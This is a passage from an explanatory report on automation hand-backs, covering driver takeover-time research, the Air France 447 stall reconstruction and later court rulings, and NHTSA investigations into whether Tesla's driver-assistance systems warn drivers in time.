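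Not every takeover needs to allow 40 seconds, because a driver who is still overcorrecting can brake and avoid obstacles. It is also unclear how much of that time an earlier warning would save, since drivers may need to feel the car respond to their own steering before they settle. But a driver who resumed control ten seconds ago is poorly placed to deal with a second problem, such as a queue of traffic just beyond the fog that blinded the camera.

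Drivers looked at the road more consistently and steered better after the regular release. Merat and colleagues attribute this to the drivers' knowing what to expect, but the comparison can't isolate that effect because the other version released control when the driver was looking elsewhere. The difference in how much the cars wandered within their lanes was also not statistically significant.

### What happens on real roads

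The November 2026 study by Wang and Zhou provides evidence from ordinary driving, which these experiments lack. Its 16,446 recordings come from 364 drivers in 99 car models, and factory-fitted systems were in control in about two-thirds of the recordings. The recordings have no takeover request from which to measure takeover time, but they show how the danger developed around the moment of disengagement.

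Among drivers who braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. Across all the reviewed takeovers in which the car was closing on the one ahead, the median minimum time-to-collision fell from 12.8 seconds in the five seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after. That is still a comfortable margin in most cases, so the typical takeover was not a near miss.

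Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 43 per cent of these, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. The time-to-collision fell below two seconds in 40 per cent of the rapid approaches, and 17 per cent of the drivers braked harder than 5 metres per second squared. In roughly three out of ten rapid approaches, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's logged data. It is unclear from the recordings whether a sensor, the software or the logging was at fault. Even so, they suggest that a good number of dangerous takeovers in ordinary traffic begin with the car failing to detect correctly what is in front of it.

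Drivers adjusted their braking to the situation. In the model that Wang and Zhou fitted to the recordings, braking depends mainly on the closing speed divided by the gap. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a driver with 20 metres left brakes about 2.3 times as hard as one with 40. People therefore do not seem to start a fixed response after a fixed delay.

### What slows people down

Zhang and colleagues used their 520 averages to estimate how much each circumstance matters. Their starting point is a driver in a conditionally automated car who is looking at a mounted screen and hears an urgent takeover request, with no other traffic to worry about. The model gives this driver an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Changing one circumstance at a time gives the following results:

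| Change | Estimated average takeover time (s) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 |
| The driver has to allow for other traffic | 2.58 |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 |
| The situation is moderately urgent | 2.75 |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 |
| The car has only partial automation | 1.62 |

The effects in this model multiply. Holding a device lengthens the takeover time by 26 per cent and traffic lengthens it by 20 per cent, so a driver with a phone in hand and cars alongside would take about 3.25 seconds.

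A handheld device delays a takeover because the driver has to put it down or drop it before steering. Zhang and colleagues cite other work of theirs in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. The delay was larger, at 1.33 seconds, when they included only experiments that compared drivers with and without a handheld device. At 108 km/h, a car travels 40 metres in that time, compared with 17 metres for the smaller estimate. In the same kind of comparison, a visual task on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when an urgent takeover is possible. Having the eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, but only a few experiments tested this.

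Traffic slows people for a different reason. They have to look around and choose between braking and changing lanes. The 2016 experiment in the first table tested the effect of traffic, and Liang and colleagues give the results for each level. Young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at every level.

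Older drivers in that experiment were about as quick as young ones. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age, even though simple reactions slow with age. Older drivers may make up for this by responding sooner than they have to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. Few of the experiments included anyone over 80. Practice had a larger effect than age, as people took over about one second faster on their second attempt.

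### A short deadline makes people faster, but not better

When Zhang and colleagues compared short and long time budgets within the same experiments, people with the longer budget took 1.35 seconds more on average to take over. They explain this with a distinction from older research on braking, between how fast people can respond and how fast they feel they need to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and shift into a better driving position before they take over. When time is short, they skip these steps, so their measured takeover times are shorter.

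Gold's drivers checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often when they had less time to take over. They also relied more on the brakes, which Gold and colleagues regard as a way to gain time when drivers don't yet know what to do. This can work, but sudden braking endangers whoever is following.

Drivers do not always take over faster when they have less notice. In the 2022 experiment, they took about the same time with four seconds' notice as with seven, and in the 2017 one they were slightly slower with the shorter notice. Both teams still recommended the longer notice, because they measured more than takeover time.

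A low average takeover time is poor evidence that a time budget is long enough. Suppose a manufacturer gives drivers four seconds and they respond after two on average. The remaining two seconds are not necessarily spare, because the drivers may have responded that quickly only out of alarm, and may have grabbed the wheel before they knew what was in the next lane. If the manufacturer cut the budget to three seconds, the average might fall too and appear to justify the cut.

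To tell whether a time budget is long enough, researchers have to look at what happens after the first input, including collisions, harsh braking and missed checks. Even these measures have to be interpreted with care. Liang and colleagues point out that a driver can keep a large time-to-collision by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may weaken their trust in the automation.

### The average hides the slow drivers

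Most takeover times are fairly short, with a long tail of slower ones, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but some people take very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. These values are illustrative, but a standard deviation of about half the mean is common in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list.

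| Time available (s) | People who need longer |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 94% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 7 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.3% |

The first row is the time before an unsteered car leaves its lane at 120 km/h in a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. Almost nobody in this distribution would respond in that time. Although the mean response time is three seconds, one person in eleven would not have touched the controls after five. After ten seconds, the figure falls to about three in a thousand. That is a small risk for one driver, but over a million takeovers it would mean about 2,700 late responses.

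These figures depend on how widely takeover times vary, as well as on the mean. If the standard deviation were 1 second instead of 1.5 and the mean stayed at 3, only 0.3 per cent of people would need more than seven seconds, rather than 2 per cent. Two takeover designs with the same average can therefore differ about sevenfold in how many people run out of time. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation tends to rise with the mean, so anything that slows the average driver usually slows the slowest drivers even more.

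The table also counts only the time to the first input. In an experiment described by Liang and colleagues, drivers needed at least four seconds after that to keep collisions below the rate the researchers had set. If everyone in the example also needs those four seconds, a seven-second budget is too short for the 41 per cent of drivers who take more than three seconds to respond, and a ten-second budget is too short for the 4 per cent who take more than six. The right buffer depends on the situation, but even a modest one can greatly increase the share of drivers who don't have enough time to take over safely.

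Researchers usually leave out anyone who doesn't respond before the collision, because that person has no takeover time. If the people in the example had a five-second budget, and researchers left out the 9 per cent who were too late, the average would fall from 3 seconds to about 2.65 even though nobody responded faster. Part of the apparent benefit of urgency could come from excluding the slowest drivers in this way.

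Very slow takeovers may be more common than a lognormal curve predicts. In the simulator drives of Eriksson and colleagues, the middle half of the takeover times spanned only 1.63 seconds, yet the slowest was 25.75 seconds. A lognormal curve fitted to that middle half would almost never produce a time that long. Those drivers were free to wait, but a driver who is asleep or has dropped a phone under the seat would also take far longer than usual.

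### What forewarned volunteers cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in a real car. Simulators are useful because researchers cannot ethically send a distracted driver towards a real crash at 120 km/h. But they may introduce two opposing errors, and there is no reason to expect these to cancel out. Volunteers know that they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower to react than they would be on a road. They also know that researchers are studying them and that something is likely to happen, which probably makes them faster.

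Most volunteers have also just learned what the takeover request looks and sounds like. Gold and colleagues demonstrated it in a practice drive, and Eriksson and colleagues issued about a dozen requests in 20 minutes. A driver who first hears the alarm eight months after buying the car has had no such practice, and has also had eight months of working automation, which a 15-minute simulator session cannot reproduce.

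The results also apply better to some hand-back designs than to others. Zhang and colleagues left out studies in which people had to keep a hand on the wheel, so their averages probably overstate the time a hands-on driver needs to start steering. In Gold's experiment, the automation kept driving until the person steered or braked, so his takeover times are not evidence that a car is safe if it releases the steering as soon as the alarm sounds.

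The experiments also have too few participants to reveal rare failures. If everyone in an experiment succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of participants, at 95 per cent confidence. For the 28 drivers whom Gold and colleagues analysed, that limit would be about 11 per cent. To show that fewer than one driver in a thousand would fail, researchers would need about 3,000 people to take over without a failure. Even if all 4,556 participants in the 129 studies had faced the same situation and succeeded, the result would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 1,500.

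## What happened when Air France 447's autopilot disconnected?

Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots flying the Airbus A330 expected some turbulence but, unlike volunteers in a simulator, did not expect the autopilot to disconnect. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

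Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres underwater, but both flight recorders still held their data. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, used that data in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) to reconstruct the flight almost second by second. Ice corrupted the airspeed readings for about a minute. Within that minute the aircraft stalled because the pilot had raised the nose, and it then fell for more than three minutes.

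### How ice makes an aircraft seem slow

An airliner calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a small tube that faces forward, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the undisturbed air. The larger the difference, the faster the aircraft is flying. In some high clouds, ice crystals bounce off the outside of the probe but collect inside the tube faster than its heater can melt them. The measured difference then shrinks, and the airspeed reading falls. In the BEA's worked example, an A330 flying at 272 knots shows 97, which corresponds to a loss of nearly nine-tenths of the pressure difference. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

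On Air France 447, the right-hand and left-hand airspeed readings dropped sharply within about a second and a half of each other. The autopilot needs at least two valid sources, so it disconnected at once, although the first drop on the left lasted less than a second. Detection and the alarm took almost none of the available time, so the pilots had nearly all of it to react.

### The stick no longer prevented a stall

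The aircraft also behaved slightly differently when the pilots took over. An A330's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. When the computers lose data they need, they switch to a simpler law.

| Control law | Stick forward or back | Stick sideways | Defence against a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets how strongly the flight path curves up or down | Sets how fast the aircraft rolls | Computers keep the wing below its stalling angle |
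| Alternate 1 | The same | The same | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | The same | Moves the roll controls directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Moves the pitch controls directly | Moves the roll controls directly | Warning only |

In normal law, a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft because the computers limit the angle of attack. If the engines lack the power to maintain altitude, the aircraft descends. Air France 447 switched to a form of alternate 2 law. The aircraft's response to sideways stick movements changed just as a gust rolled it to the right, and the co-pilot flying moved the stick almost from stop to stop. In pitch, the stick worked much as before, but the pilot could now stall the aircraft.

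The airspeed readings recovered in less than a minute, but the disturbance left the aircraft in alternate law, without stall protection, for the rest of the flight.

### From the alarm to the sea

The captain had gone to rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat immediately took the controls and said so aloud, and the co-pilot on the left monitored him.

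| Time since disconnection | The aircraft | What the pilots saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Level at 35,000 feet, starting to roll right | Autopilot alarm |
| 3 s | Engine thrust locked at its last setting | Steering guidance disappears from the displays |
| 5 to 8 s | Nose rising | Two stall warnings, each shorter than a second |
| 21 s | Nose 11 degrees up, climbing fast | Steering guidance returns, calling for a climb |
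| 31 s | About 37,000 feet, still climbing | Left airspeed correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 s | 37,500 feet, still climbing | Continuous stall warning |
| 52 s | Wing stalling | Strong shaking |
| About 1 min | Highest point, 38,000 feet | All three airspeeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 1 min 37 s | 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute | Captain returns; airspeeds and stall warning soon cut out |
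| About 2 min 12 s | Pilot lowers the nose | Airspeeds and stall warning return |
| 4 min 12 s | Close to the sea | Ground proximity warning |
| 4 min 23 s | Impact | |

The co-pilot on the left recognised the basic fault quickly. After 11 seconds he said, "we've lost the speeds", and mentioned the change of control law. He then saw that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot pushed the nose down, but not far enough to stop the climb.

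The climb used up speed. Ignoring thrust and drag, an aircraft that starts at speed *v* and climbs a height *h* slows to:

**New speed = √(v² − 2gh)**

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. An A330 with a true speed of 237 metres per second that climbs 2,500 feet, or 762 metres, slows to about 203 metres per second, a loss of 14 per cent. A slower wing needs a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight. In cruise, each 25 knots of lost airspeed adds about a degree, and the stall warning sounds only about a degree and a half above the normal cruising angle. That threshold rises as the aircraft slows, but Flight 447's angle of attack eventually reached it.

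When the continuous warning began, the pilot set full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The automatic trim, which still worked in alternate law, followed his inputs and moved the horizontal stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up over the next minute. The stabiliser stayed there until the impact.

### A minute of bad data, 46 seconds to the warning

The left display showed a wrong airspeed for 29 seconds. The right-hand probe had recovered for good by 41 seconds after the disconnection, so at least two of the three sources were correct five seconds before the continuous stall warning began. But the crew had switched the right-hand display to the third source, whose probe recovered last, so the flying pilot had no valid airspeed on his display until about a minute after the disconnection.

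The airspeed readings disappeared again later, this time because the aircraft had stalled. It was falling so steeply, with its nose still up, that air no longer flowed into the probes properly.

After the autopilot disconnected, the crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and 52 before the shaking became strong enough that test pilots would regard it as a clear deterrent. The time before the stall was short because of the pilot's stick inputs, not the disconnection itself. When the BEA simulated the same flight without any stick inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left while its pitch and height changed little. The crew would have had to level the wings but would not have needed to correct the height.

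It is harder to say how long recovery remained possible. When the warning became continuous, the angle of attack was about 6 degrees, and lowering the nose promptly should have been enough. By the time the captain came back, the angle exceeded 40 degrees. The BEA could simulate the flight for only three seconds after the warning began, because there was no flight-test data for an A330 that far into a stall.

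The controls still had some effect a little over two minutes after the disconnection. When the pilot pushed the nose down then, the angle of attack decreased and the airspeed readings came back. The BEA refers to actions "that would have made recovery possible", which the crew never took. If a recovery had needed 15,000 feet, a figure used here only for illustration, the crew would have had more than two minutes after the continuous warning began to start it, because the aircraft passed that height roughly three minutes after the disconnection. They would have needed to understand that they were stalling and then hold the nose down for much longer than they did.

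### What the pilots saw, and what they had to work out

The alarm was loud and could only mean that the autopilot had disconnected, but it did not identify the cause. A central screen listed the systems that had stopped working, up to seven lines at a time. The left-hand pilot read out some of these messages in no clear order. To find the right procedure, the crew had to work back from the list to the conflicting airspeed readings that had caused it, much as the 737 MAX crews did. The BEA concluded that the cockpit lacked a clear display of the airspeed inconsistency, even though the computers had detected it.

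The altitude reading was also wrong. The computers use airspeed to correct it, so when the measured speeds dropped sharply, the main displays showed the aircraft 300 to 350 feet too low. A pilot who believed that reading had a reason to raise the nose slightly, but the error would not explain a climb of 3,000 feet.

The A330's flight director uses two crossbars to show the pilot where to steer. The bars vanished when the computers lost valid data and returned automatically when two sources agreed again. When they returned 21 seconds after the disconnection, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. From 42 seconds, the target was 1,400 feet a minute, which the bars showed for almost a minute while the aircraft stalled. The pilot had already raised the nose before the first of these targets appeared, so the bars did not start the climb, but they may well have made it look correct.

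Another symbol, an arrow, predicts the airspeed ten seconds ahead. When the right-hand probe cleared, its reading jumped, which made the arrow on the flying pilot's display show an acceleration, possibly a large one, at about the time the stall warning began. Pilots learn to fear excessive speed, which could damage older aircraft. The A330's wing and control system make this danger much smaller. A pilot who thought the aircraft was going too fast would have raised the nose and might have taken the shaking as confirmation. The recordings cannot show whether the flying pilot thought this.

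The stall warning's angle-of-attack threshold depends on the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. When all three probes iced up, the false low speeds raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, so the first two warnings each stopped after less than a second. The BEA calculated that the second should have lasted about two seconds longer and that another should have followed. The crew could easily have mistaken such brief warnings for false alarms.

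The stall warning's logic later caused the crew a more serious problem. When all three measured airspeeds drop below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the warning. Airbus designed this rule to prevent false alarms when too little air flows past the sensors. But at an angle of attack above 40 degrees, the measured airspeeds fell that low while the aircraft was fully stalled. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds when it stopped, about three seconds after the captain entered the cockpit. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

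The pilots had no display of the angle of attack, and the marker that normally shows the stall speed disappears from the airspeed scale when the flight computers reject the air data. They had to work out that the plane had stalled from its nose attitude, the shaking, the stall warning and how fast it was falling.

### Thirteen crews who lost their airspeed and landed

The BEA compared Air France 447 with 13 other flights on which an A330 or the closely related A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Air France and Qatar Airways operated four each, the Brazilian airline TAM and Air Caraïbes two each, and Northwest one. The BEA left out several other known cases because it had too little information about them.

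| | The 13 other flights | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | All 13 | Yes |
| Longest continuous loss of valid airspeed | 3 min 20 s | About 1 min before the stall |
| Stall warning | 9 flights | Yes |
| Unplanned change in altitude | Within about 1,000 feet | Climb of 3,000 feet, then the stall |
| Signs that the crew used the unreliable-airspeed procedure | None | None |

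The procedure for unreliable airspeed begins with actions the crew performs from memory. They switch off the remaining automation, then set a known nose attitude and engine thrust. These settings produce a roughly known speed, so the crew can fly without the airspeed display. For the A330 in cruise, the attitude is 5 degrees nose-up. None of the 13 crews appears to have tried to set it, and four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed.

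These crews survived mostly by giving priority to the flight path and keeping roughly the cruising attitude, or by descending to gain a larger margin above the stall. Five descended deliberately after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. All the crews eventually got the autopilot back, but switching it on too early was risky. Seven did so during the event, and in two of those cases the autopilot was using two airspeeds that matched but were both wrong.

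The BEA also compared statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Few of these crews used the unreliable airspeed procedure either. Some couldn't choose among procedures because so many warnings were active. Others were certain that their airspeeds were wrong, and thought the procedure was for crews who were still in doubt because its title used the word "unreliable". Many heard the stall warning and considered it inconsistent with the rest of the situation.

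The closest case to Air France 447 is a TAM flight in November 2003, which the BEA discusses separately because it had no crew report. At 36,000 feet, ice blocked at least two probes and the autopilot disconnected. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees, the angle at which Airbus's test pilots later found the A330's shaking severe. But each time the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down hard. The sequence lasted four minutes, and the forces were violent enough to lift anyone without a seat belt, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

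The Air France 447 crew was not unique in first pitching the nose up or in failing to use the procedure. Air France 447 and the TAM flight diverged in how the pilots responded to the stall warning. It would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to skill, because the TAM crew came close to losing control, and some of the 13 crews may have had shorter or less confusing failures. Thirteen safe flights also cannot rule out a true accident rate as high as about one in five.

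The comparison shows that the A330 gave its pilots enough time if they held the attitude steady. A safe hand-back depended on their doing so, because crews hardly ever used the procedure that was meant to ensure it. The BEA listed as one of the causes that airlines, the manufacturer and regulators had not recognised, and so had not corrected, crews' repeated failure to apply the procedure.

### Startle, training, displays or teamwork?

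The BEA set up a group of pilots, a doctor and a cognitive scientist to consider whether another crew would have behaved the same way. Its conclusions combine several explanations that people often treat as alternatives.

Startle fits the first ten seconds best. A sudden alarm interrupted a quiet night flight, and the pilot reacted with large, fast movements. The BEA concluded that the co-pilots managed the startle effect poorly and that it put them under heavy emotional strain. Startle can explain how the climb began, but a reflex doesn't last four minutes, so it can't fully explain why the pilots failed to end the climb.

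Training explains more of what followed. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous year or so, but the BEA found that they had no high-altitude training in either the procedure for it or manual flying. Their stall exercises dated from years earlier, when they qualified on other Airbus models. The flying pilot had 2,936 hours of experience, 807 of them on this type of aircraft, but very few can have involved flying by hand in thin air without stall protection. Inadequate training, unlike a weakness peculiar to these three pilots, also explains why the other crews neglected the procedure.

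Misleading displays help explain why the pilots failed to correct the error. The BEA accepted that the flight director might have convinced them that their actions were right, and that the short warnings at the start could have made the later ones seem false. It also cited research in which people under heavy workload ignored alarms, particularly rare ones that contradicted what they saw. But the displays don't fully explain the failure, because they also provided good evidence, which the left-hand pilot read well enough to tell his colleague to descend.

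His warning did not save the aircraft, which the BEA blamed on the late recognition of the wrong flight path and the flying pilot's insufficient correction. It also found that startle and confusion had weakened the division of work between the two pilots. From 45 seconds onwards, the left-hand pilot spent part of his effort calling the captain. At 92 seconds, he took over the controls, but the right-hand pilot took them back almost at once, and neither said clearly what he was doing. Later both moved their sticks at the same time.

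No single explanation covers the whole sequence. The stall warning was probably the weakest point, because it was the last signal that could have led to an easy recovery, and the earlier false readings and lack of practice had made it less convincing to the pilots.

Later events suggest that better preparation and clearer messages help. AeroInside's *British Airways A321 at Edinburgh on Jun 16th 2012, unreliable airspeeds* quotes UK investigators who concluded, after two safely handled cases, that training for unreliable air data "can be effective". The BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 4R-ABM operated by Srilankan Airlines* describes a crew who took off with one probe heater out of order and received a probe heating warning in flight. When the autopilot later disconnected, a message reported that the air data sources disagreed, and the crew carried out the unreliable-speed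 procedure. They had more notice and a more specific message than the Air France pilots, though one flight cannot show which of these mattered.

Airbus has also changed the alerts. The ATSB reports that Airbus planned to add a red warning that all airspeeds are uncertain, starting with new A320-family aircraft in 2019. The warning would bring up the right procedure directly.

### The Paris convictions

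On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Reuters' *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* confirms the verdict, which came three years after a lower court acquitted both companies. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the lower court had found some imprudent errors but no indisputable causal link to the crash.

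The appeal court disagreed about the link. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" that Air France and Airbus could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate training. JBizNews' *Airbus and Air France Convicted of Manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) adds that the court faulted Airbus for underestimating the danger of the probes and not warning airlines enough, and Air France for its training.

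The BEA does not assign blame, while the court had to decide who was criminally responsible for leaving pilots unprepared for a known fault. If both are read as accounts of what caused the stall, the word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's sequence, in which the pilot's inputs are central. The 13 comparison flights support the court's view that the companies could have foreseen trouble, but they are weaker support for the view that a crash had to follow.

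The convictions are not final. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and argued that the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that Air France will also appeal.

### Two stall warnings on the way to Heathrow

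On 6 July 2026, a British Airways A320 flying from Düsseldorf as BA919 had an air data failure while approaching London Heathrow. The BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, a short notice based on information from the UK authorities, reports that the failure triggered a stall warning and that the crew flew in alternate law and declared an urgency, one step below a mayday. A second stall warning followed at 3,000 feet, and the recovery may have been aggressive. The crew then declared a mayday and landed without further trouble.

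The two warnings came on separate approaches. IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* reports that the crew abandoned the first approach and ran their checklists in a holding pattern. During the recovery on the second approach, the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet. *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* (de Vries, 2026) cautions that this height comes from secondary reports, not from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

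The crew of BA919 had some advantages over the Air France pilots. They had time in the holding pattern to prepare for flying without the usual protections, and the first warning had alerted them to the problem before the second came. However, they had far less height. An aircraft falling as fast as Air France 447 would lose 3,000 feet in about 16 seconds. A crew at that height can't wait to find out whether a stall warning is genuine, but reacting abruptly to a false one is dangerous so close to the ground.

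It is not known whether either warning was genuine. The AAIB has not said that the aircraft stalled or confirmed press claims that the first officer made a mistake. It has classified the event as a serious incident involving loss of control in flight. As of 31 July 2026, it had not determined why the air data unit failed or given a date for its report. Investigators will also have to explain why the aircraft lost its protections, because one faulty source out of three should normally leave two that agree.

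## What do crash investigations show about warnings in driver-assistance cars?

The data that survive a car crash often show whether the driver got a warning and how late it came, though they are rarely as complete as the record from Air France 447.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" warns drivers in time when glare, fog or dust degrades its cameras. It opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

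In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed by then, the system gave no alert or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A car can warn its driver if it detects either the poor visibility or the obstacle, but a car that relies only on cameras can miss both at once.

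Tesla began developing an update to its visibility detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents, which could be better evidence about the update if those cars were running it.

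Nine crashes in 3.2 million cars cannot give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the system warned drivers in time when there was fog or glare. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes the count could be too low as a result.

### What NHTSA wants to know

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how long each interval described earlier lasts, from the first obscured view to disengagement. Tesla must give these figures for every version of its sensing since 2020, and separately for light and heavy fog if the system responds to them differently. NHTSA also asked whether the car slows or steers before the system disengages, which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how long before each crash the last visibility alert came.

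The separate intervals help show what needs fixing. Suppose two cars drive into dust, and each alerts its driver seven seconds later, one second before a crash. The first car takes all seven seconds to detect the dust. The second detects it after one second but waits six more before alerting the driver. Both warnings come too late to be useful, but the first car needs better detection, while the second only needs to alert its driver sooner once it has detected the dust.

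NHTSA has also asked about the form of the alerts. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Tesla may have wanted to avoid needless chimes, but drivers could overlook a silent yellow message, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* overlooked the small letters on the ship's GPS receiver. NHTSA has also requested the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses in Tesla's tests, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced unnecessary braking.

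The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to prepare to take over when fog appears.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was apparently still open in early December, and neither side had published the intervals.

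### Less than one second, on average

An earlier NHTSA investigation, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or roadwork vehicles. Autopilot, Tesla's older partial automation system, combines cruise control with a lane-keeping function called Autosteer. In these crashes, it gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact.

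Fortune (2022) correctly reported this figure as an average, but people often repeat it as if it applied to every crash. NHTSA didn't publish the individual times, which may have varied widely. If Autopilot had disengaged 0.4 seconds before impact in 15 of the crashes and six seconds before in the other, the average would still be only 0.75 seconds. The figure also covers just these 16 crashes, out of the 956 that NHTSA eventually reviewed.

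A more serious accusation is that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off before impact so that the company could blame the driver. NHTSA's summary doesn't explain why Autopilot switched off, but it reports that a forward collision warning came on in most of the crashes and that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half, so the cars had often detected the obstacle before impact. Autopilot may have switched off because it had finally detected something it could not handle, or because the driver or the emergency brakes intervened. We can't tell which explanation is right from the average time between switch-off and impact.

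### Did the late release take away the drivers' time?

A system that disengages one second before impact does so too late to warn the driver. At 108 km/h, a driver who immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared would still hit the obstacle at about 79 km/h. Any delay in reacting would make the impact speed higher.

But the drivers didn't have to wait for the release, because they could brake or steer at any time. In the crashes with video, they could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, so most of their time to react passed while Autopilot was still driving.

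When NHTSA closed the investigation, it published figures for a larger group of crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports, for 109 of these crashes, how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
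| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Braking at the same rate, a car at 108 km/h needs 64 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A driver who sees a stationary obstacle five seconds ahead has almost three seconds to start braking. That should be enough for someone watching the road, and in 59 of the 109 crashes the driver had at least that long. If the driver could see the obstacle for less than two seconds, even an instant response could only have made the crash less severe.

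NHTSA could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. In 78 per cent, the driver steered less than a second before the crash or not at all.

These numbers make it hard to blame the release for most of the crashes, but they don't show that such inattentive drivers would have crashed anyway. The 82 per cent figure covers only drivers who crashed, not those who looked up in time and drove on. It also doesn't measure what the same drivers would have done with an earlier alarm. In Gold's simulator, five to seven seconds' notice was enough for distracted volunteers to start braking or steering, though not smoothly. To give its driver similar notice, a Tesla would have had to recognise a parked fire engine from about 150 metres away.

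Autopilot may also have helped make the drivers inattentive. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, so they were passing the car's own test. Nine of them had received no alert about their attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine received none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) records that the agency then opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy worked. No comparison shows how the same drivers would have behaved on the same roads without Autopilot, so how much it contributed to the crashes remains uncertain. The clearest problem is that these drivers had no effective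 warning while they still had time to react.

### When only the steering stops

In another group of crashes from the same investigation, the release did matter. In its detailed analysis, NHTSA identified 55 cases in which the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer accidentally by turning the wheel too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. The car held its speed and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases, it crashed less than five seconds after the steering support stopped.

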